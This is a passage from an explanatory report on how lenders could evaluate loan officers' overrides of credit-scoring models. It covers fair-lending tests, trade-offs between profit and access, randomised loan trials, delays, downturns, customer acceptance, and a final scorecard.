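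As an alternative, Sargeant and colleagues propose *selective friction*, in which the officer always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. They consider this legally safer because every applicant still benefits from the model's information, but they leave open whether it leads to better decisions. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does, because its professionals received a warning about bias and still followed the biased model as often as others followed the fair one.

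The paper contains no loan data, so it can't show that referral harms anyone. Referral helps some applicants. The café owner got her loan because an officer looked at her file, and a lender that stopped referring people with thin records might decline them instead. A lender could check whether referral harms a group by comparing how long referred applicants in each group wait, how many it approves and how many of those repay. A lender that left referred applicants out of its override figures would miss any such harm.

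### What fair-lending teams check

US lenders have been testing their models for discrimination for decades, mostly out of public view. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how this testing works. Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a team responsible for the testing.

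The team usually first rates how much a model could affect customers. It then looks for inputs that reveal or closely track a protected characteristic, and some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. For the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, it compares results between groups, often with the adverse impact ratio. If the gap is too large, many lenders search for a *less discriminatory algorithm*, a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most do this by removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. A few build thousands of versions and choose the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the original.

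Lenders vary a great deal in how seriously they look for fairer models. Business managers decide whether to adopt the fairer model, and some refuse to give up any accuracy. Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build models, and some won't show them the test results, so a developer may learn that a model has failed without learning why. One lawyer's bank often didn't run statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change. Outside mortgages, lenders generally have no record of their customers' race and have to estimate it, commonly from surname and address.

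All these checks concern the model. Neither the researchers' interview questions nor their published findings mention overrides, so the study doesn't establish whether lenders compare overrides between groups. Some may do so in work the interviews didn't cover, and the sample included no small lenders. But the tests the interviewees described would give Harbour Bank's model a perfect result and would not detect the ten-point gap in the bank's final decisions.

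To find that gap, a bank would have to compare different groups' low-side and high-side override rates among applicants with similar scores, then read the files behind any difference. Mortgage lenders already report most of the data this requires. A bank that lends to cafés would usually have to estimate its applicants' race first, and mistakes in the estimates would tend to make a real gap look smaller.

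Lenders may soon have less reason to look for disparate impact. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that regulators' examinations drove their work more than the threat of lawsuits did. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has removed liability for disparate impact from Regulation B, its rule for applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Courts have consistently found that the Act itself prohibits disparate impact, and the rule change does not settle that question. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, also prohibits it.

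The change does not affect disparate treatment, so an officer who declines someone because of her race still breaks the law, but this is hard to prove. Before it changed the rule, the CFPB had already said that it would not pursue bias assessments based only on statistics, so a gap in override rates would not be enough by itself. Unless officers have to record why they made each override, a bank or an examiner will have little other evidence.

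## Which goals the decision system should be scored against

Lenders usually train a scoring model to predict one outcome, such as default within a year or two. By that measure, a customer who skips meals to keep up her payments is a success, and a default that costs the bank $500 is as bad as one that costs it $27,000. A bank that judges its officers' overrides by the same measure will also overlook customers' hardship and the size of its losses.

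Several groups have an interest in the decision. The bank's owners want profit, and the lending department's manager has to pay the staff who read the files. Applicants who would repay want a loan at a fair price and a quick answer. Consumer-protection agencies worry about applicants who would be better off without the loan, and the law requires lenders to treat everyone fairly. Depositors and bank supervisors need the bank to survive a recession.

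These goals can conflict even when the model works well. *Profits and Social Impacts* uses data from lenders in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia that approved some small loans at random. Two of the three could have raised their average profit margin by 7 to 9 percentage points by using machine learning to choose borrowers, but this would have made it harder for women and lower-income households to get credit. A lender can protect the mix of borrowers and still keep part of the gain. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, doing so would have cut the gain by about half in South Africa, to 3.6 points, and by 36% in the Philippines, to 5.5 points.

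Wider access to credit doesn't guarantee fair prices either. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reviews work by Fuster and colleagues, who modelled the US mortgage market and found that machine learning could expand credit overall while widening the gap in interest rates between racial groups. A bank that compared only approval rates would miss that gap.

### Two policies for the same 1,000 applicants

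Of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, 905 would repay. Under policy A, the skilled officers approve 50 applicants the model declines (low-side overrides) and refuse 40 it approves (high-side overrides). Under policy C, officers approve 100 applicants the model declines, 14 of whom default, and refuse none it approves.

| | Model alone | Policy A | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 700 | 710 | 800 |
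| Loans that default | 35 | 31 | 49 |
| Wrongful declines | 240 | 226 | 154 |
| Profit | 455,000 | 493,000 | 457,000 |

Policy A earns more and leads to fewer defaults, but it turns away 72 more people who would have repaid. Policy C earns 36,000 less, so the bank gives up 500 for each wrongful decline that C avoids. These totals include the bank's profit from lending to the extra borrowers, but not the value of the loan to the borrower and to other people, such as a café's employees. If that value is more than 500 per borrower, and defaulting does not harm the borrower, C is the better policy.

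Defaults do cause harm, and C leads to 18 more of them. If avoiding a wrongful decline is worth *w* beyond the bank's profit, and a default does *h* worth of harm beyond the bank's loss, C is better when

72*w* > 36,000 + 18*h*, or *w* > 500 + *h*/4.

If debt collection and the loss of later credit do 2,000 worth of harm to a borrower who defaults, avoiding a wrongful decline has to be worth more than 1,000 for C to win. If the harm is 6,000, avoiding a wrongful decline has to be worth more than 2,000. The bank can't find *w* and *h* in its accounts, so it has to set them by judgement. It should do this before the results come in, because once they are in, a manager who already prefers C can always find a weight that makes it win.

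Researchers sometimes choose which goals to score against without drawing attention to the choice. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) describes a simulation that tracks the lender's profit and the applicants' wealth separately, which is better than tracking profit alone. But simulated applicants gain wealth when they repay a loan and lose none when they default. A loan therefore can never hurt an applicant in the simulation, so anyone who cared only about applicants' wealth would approve everyone.

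### Whether the loan helps the borrower

A lender can learn more about *w* and *h* by approving some rejected applicants at random and following everyone in the trial. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, did this with a South African lender whose scoring model recommended decisions and whose branch staff made the final ones. Senior managers thought their staff were too strict. The typical loan in the trial was $127, about 40% of the borrower's monthly income, repaid over four months at an annual rate of 200%.

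For the trial, officers marked each rejected applicant as clearly unsuitable or marginal. A computer then randomly selected some of the marginal applicants for approval. The sample was 787 people, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. Managers had told the officers to approve everyone selected, but the officers' pay encouraged caution, and they approved only 53%. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone the computer had selected with everyone it hadn't, whether or not they got a loan. Comparing only borrowers would have mixed the effect of the loan with the officers' skill in choosing them. Since about half of the selected group got loans, the effect on a borrower was roughly twice the difference between the groups.

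Six to twelve months later, people in the selected group were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry. They also reported more stress and depression. A lender that recorded only repayment would have missed these effects. After 15 to 27 months, people in the selected group were more likely to have a credit score, and their scores were no worse, which is some evidence against a debt trap. The extra loans seem to have been profitable, though much less so than the lender's ordinary loans, and the exact profit depends on assumptions about costs.

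These benefits may not extend to other loans. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes an experiment in Manila that used credit scoring to randomise approvals for marginal small-business borrowers. It found no support for the usual argument that such loans increase profits, business size and household spending. *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Nigeria that randomly approved people for phone-based loans the lender would otherwise have denied. Those approved reported substantially higher well-being after three months, but getting a larger loan made no difference. A review of digital credit by Blumenstock, Park and Robinson found little evidence of consistent benefits and no study showing statistically significant harm, although customers often didn't understand the terms.

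An average can also hide people whom the loan hurts. The Nigerian team is developing a score that predicts whether an applicant will benefit from a loan, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users*. Lenders could use it alongside an ordinary credit score. The description assumes that people who benefit are also more likely to repay. When an applicant is likely to repay but unlikely to benefit, the lender still has to decide whether to refuse a profitable customer for her own good, even though she may disagree that a refusal would help her.

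Default can also hurt the lender beyond the original loan. Lenders typically refuse to lend again to people who have defaulted, even when the cause was a temporary misfortune. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* points out that the borrower then loses access to credit and the lender loses the income it could have earned from later loans.

### Staff cost and delay

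Suppose an officer's time costs the bank 20 per file. Policy A requires officers to read all 1,000 files, while policy C requires them to read only the 300 that the model declines. After staff costs, the bank earns 473,000 under A, 451,000 under C, and 455,000 with the model alone. A bank interested only in profit would now choose the model alone over C. But staff costs also narrow the gap between A and C to 22,000, so a bank that chooses C over A gives up only about 306 for each wrongful decline it avoids.

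Reading files takes time, and some applicants won't wait. The skilled officers' overrides add 38,000 to profit before staff costs, but the bank would lose that gain if the delay sent 38 of its 679 good borrowers to a faster lender. The safest borrowers are the most likely to leave, because other lenders want them too. A bank should count applicants who withdraw while waiting for an officer, although its records may not show them as either approvals or declines.

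For some loans, a short delay may be good for both borrower and lender. *Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023) studied an online lender in Mexico that made loans of about $75 to $150 for up to 30 days, at annual rates of up to 479%. The lender sent out approved loans in batches two to four times a day, at varying times that borrowers didn't know. Borrowers who just missed a batch waited about ten hours longer than those who just made it, which roughly doubled the wait, and they were 21% less likely to default.

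Burlando and colleagues inferred the batch times from clusters of payments, and dropped loans from the first 20 minutes after each cut-off because those seemed to be harder cases. They also couldn't establish why waiting helped. Some borrowers may have had time to reconsider how to spend the money, or to discuss it with their families. The effect of a ten-hour wait for a payday-style loan is also weak evidence of how a delay would affect a business that needs $40,000 to replace a broken oven and reopen. But the result suggests that a lender shouldn't count every hour saved as a benefit to the borrower.

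### Performance in a downturn

The ranking of policies can also change with the economy. Suppose a recession doubles everyone's risk of default, and the bank makes the same decisions as before. Policy A's profit falls from 493,000 to 276,000, and the model's from 455,000 to 210,000. Policy C's falls from 457,000 to 114,000, which takes C from slightly ahead of the model to 96,000 behind. Fewer of the people C approves now repay. For C to beat A, avoiding a wrongful decline has to be worth more than 3,000, even if harm to borrowers is ignored. A bank that tested C only in good years would underestimate the cost of using it to widen access.

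In a downturn, the bank's customers have a different concern, which is whether they can still borrow. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, studies this in Italy by comparing 2019 with 2020, when Covid-19 closed much of the economy. Nine of the 124 banks in the data used AI to help assess borrowers at the start of 2019, and five more adopted it during the period. The paper compares loans to the same company from different banks in the same quarter, so that a difference in lending would not simply reflect how much the company wanted to borrow.

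Researchers studied how a bank treated long-standing customers. The table shows the effect on term loans, which are loans for a fixed period, when a customer's relationship with the bank is about 2.7 times as long (one unit on the study's logarithmic scale).

| Effect of a longer relationship (percentage points) | Banks using AI | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly growth in lending, 2019 | +0.75 | −0.45 |
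| Quarterly growth in lending, 2020 | +0.65 | +0.91 |
| Interest rate, 2019 | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| Interest rate, 2020 | +0.05 | +0.07 |

In 2019, the other banks lent less freely to long-standing customers and charged them more, probably because rivals knew too little about these companies to compete for them. In 2020, they lent these customers more and reduced the extra interest, while the AI banks hardly changed. In effect, the other banks' long-standing customers accepted worse terms in normal times in return for better terms in the crisis, much like buying insurance.

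In 2019 the AI banks treated long-standing customers better than the other banks did, and in 2020 the two groups did not differ significantly. This does not mean that the AI banks abandoned their customers. Companies with a long-standing main lender raised investment and employment more during the crisis. This effect was weaker if the main lender used AI, but Gambacorta and colleagues describe the difference as limited.

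AI may not be the cause. In conference slides with the same title as the working paper, Ruzzier (2025), an economist at the Bank of Spain, pointed out that larger banks were more likely to use AI and tend to rely less on relationships anyway. State guarantees covered much of the lending in 2020, and earlier research had found that companies with longer relationships were more likely to get them. The working paper found no overall difference between AI banks and other banks in their use of guarantees, but it didn't compare which customers received them. The method also excluded companies that borrowed from only one bank, and those companies probably depended on their bank the most.

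Ruzzier suggested two ways AI might be causing the effect. An AI bank might apply the same rules whatever the state of the economy, or it might follow each company's current figures closely enough to tell a temporary problem from a permanent one. If the second explanation is right, the effect should vary with how much data a company produces. The answer matters for override rules because a bank needs officers who can adjust to a crisis if its model can't, but may not need them if the model adjusts well.

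The study has no data on overrides, and it treats a bank as using AI on all its loans once it adopts the technology. It also doesn't report whether banks' 2020 loans were repaid. A bank that lends more to old customers in a recession may be saving sound businesses, or it may be keeping failing ones alive to avoid admitting a loss. In Khoei's US car-loan study, underwriters may have held defaults down in the pandemic partly by lending less. A downturn test should therefore record both losses and how much the bank lent, since a bank can improve either at the expense of the other.

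### Whether customers accept the decision

A good decision helps a customer only if the customer accepts it. The German savings-bank experiment by Yang and colleagues measured acceptance directly, though it concerned investing rather than lending. Customers at two branches received €100 for each of ten personal loans and decided whether to invest it in the loan. The loans were real past loans from an online platform, so the researchers knew which had defaulted. Customers first decided alone, then received advice and decided again.

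One experiment randomly assigned customers to receive advice from AI alone, advice from a banker who had used AI, or the banker's advice with no mention of AI. The 130 customers in the final analysis were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow advice from a banker with AI than from AI alone. On the four loans where the banker and the AI gave identical advice, customers followed it in 79% of decisions when it came from the banker and 68% when it came from the AI. Not mentioning AI made no significant difference.

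Both sources gave the right recommendation for seven of the ten loans, so following the advice usually led to a better result. Customers who heard from a banker earned an estimated 45% more, but this figure comes from a logarithmic scale and doesn't mean their average earnings were 45% higher. The comparison between the banker with AI and AI alone included only 87 people and ten loans.

None of these customers was applying for a loan, and an applicant can't choose to ignore a refusal. Acceptance matters more when the bank makes a counteroffer, as it did to the café owner. A lender could randomly assign an officer or the software to present the same counteroffer, then record how many applicants accept and how many later repay. It could also ask applicants what they think of the process. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) includes a survey that asks people to imagine being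 a mortgage client and rate how acceptable it would be for an employee, or an AI, to assess their risk of not repaying. A lender that surveys its own applicants should do so before telling them the result, or their answers may mostly reflect whether they got the loan.

### A scorecard for override rules

A lender can keep these results separate instead of combining them into one number. It can trade profit against access, using weights like *w* and *h*, but it can't make up for illegal discrimination by earning more. Its board should decide in advance which goals are limits, which can be traded off, and how large a difference would justify a change. Most lenders will have too few overrides to judge every goal each year, so some results will only be reasons to collect more evidence.

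The comparisons below use the lotteries and random groups described earlier, or a range of estimates where a bank can't run them.

| Goal | Measure | Comparison | Time window | Result that should change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit on all final decisions, after staff cost | The model alone | Full term of the loans | One kind of override loses money: stop allowing it |
| Access | Wrongful declines | A random sample of refused applicants who receive loans | Full term, with late payments in the first year as an early sign | The sample defaults less often than the break-even rate: restrict high-side overrides or move the cut-off |
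| Avoiding harmful debt | Defaults, income, hardship and stress | Similar applicants, with approval decided at random | 6 to 12 months, then about two years | Borrowers end up worse off than people the bank refused: stop those low-side overrides, even if they are profitable |
| Fair treatment | Override rates in both directions, and profit on loans, by group | Applicants with similar scores and finances | Quarterly for overrides, full term for profit | A gap that the files don't explain: require a second review and correct the cause |
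| Staff cost | Cost of each file an officer reads | Profit that overrides add per file | Yearly | Cost exceeds the gain, and no other goal justifies it: refer fewer files |
| Speed | Time to a decision, and withdrawals while waiting | Similar files decided by the model alone | Monthly | The bank loses more from withdrawals than it gains from overrides: narrow the range of scores it refers |
| Soundness in a downturn | Losses and amount lent, by type of override | The model alone, under the same conditions | A past recession or a yearly stress test, then the next downturn | Overrides pay only in good years: cap their total. The model misses the change: give officers more authority |
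| Customer acceptance | Share of offers accepted, and later repayment | The same offer from an officer or from software, at random | Until signing, then full term | Officers win more acceptances but also more defaults: change how they present offers |
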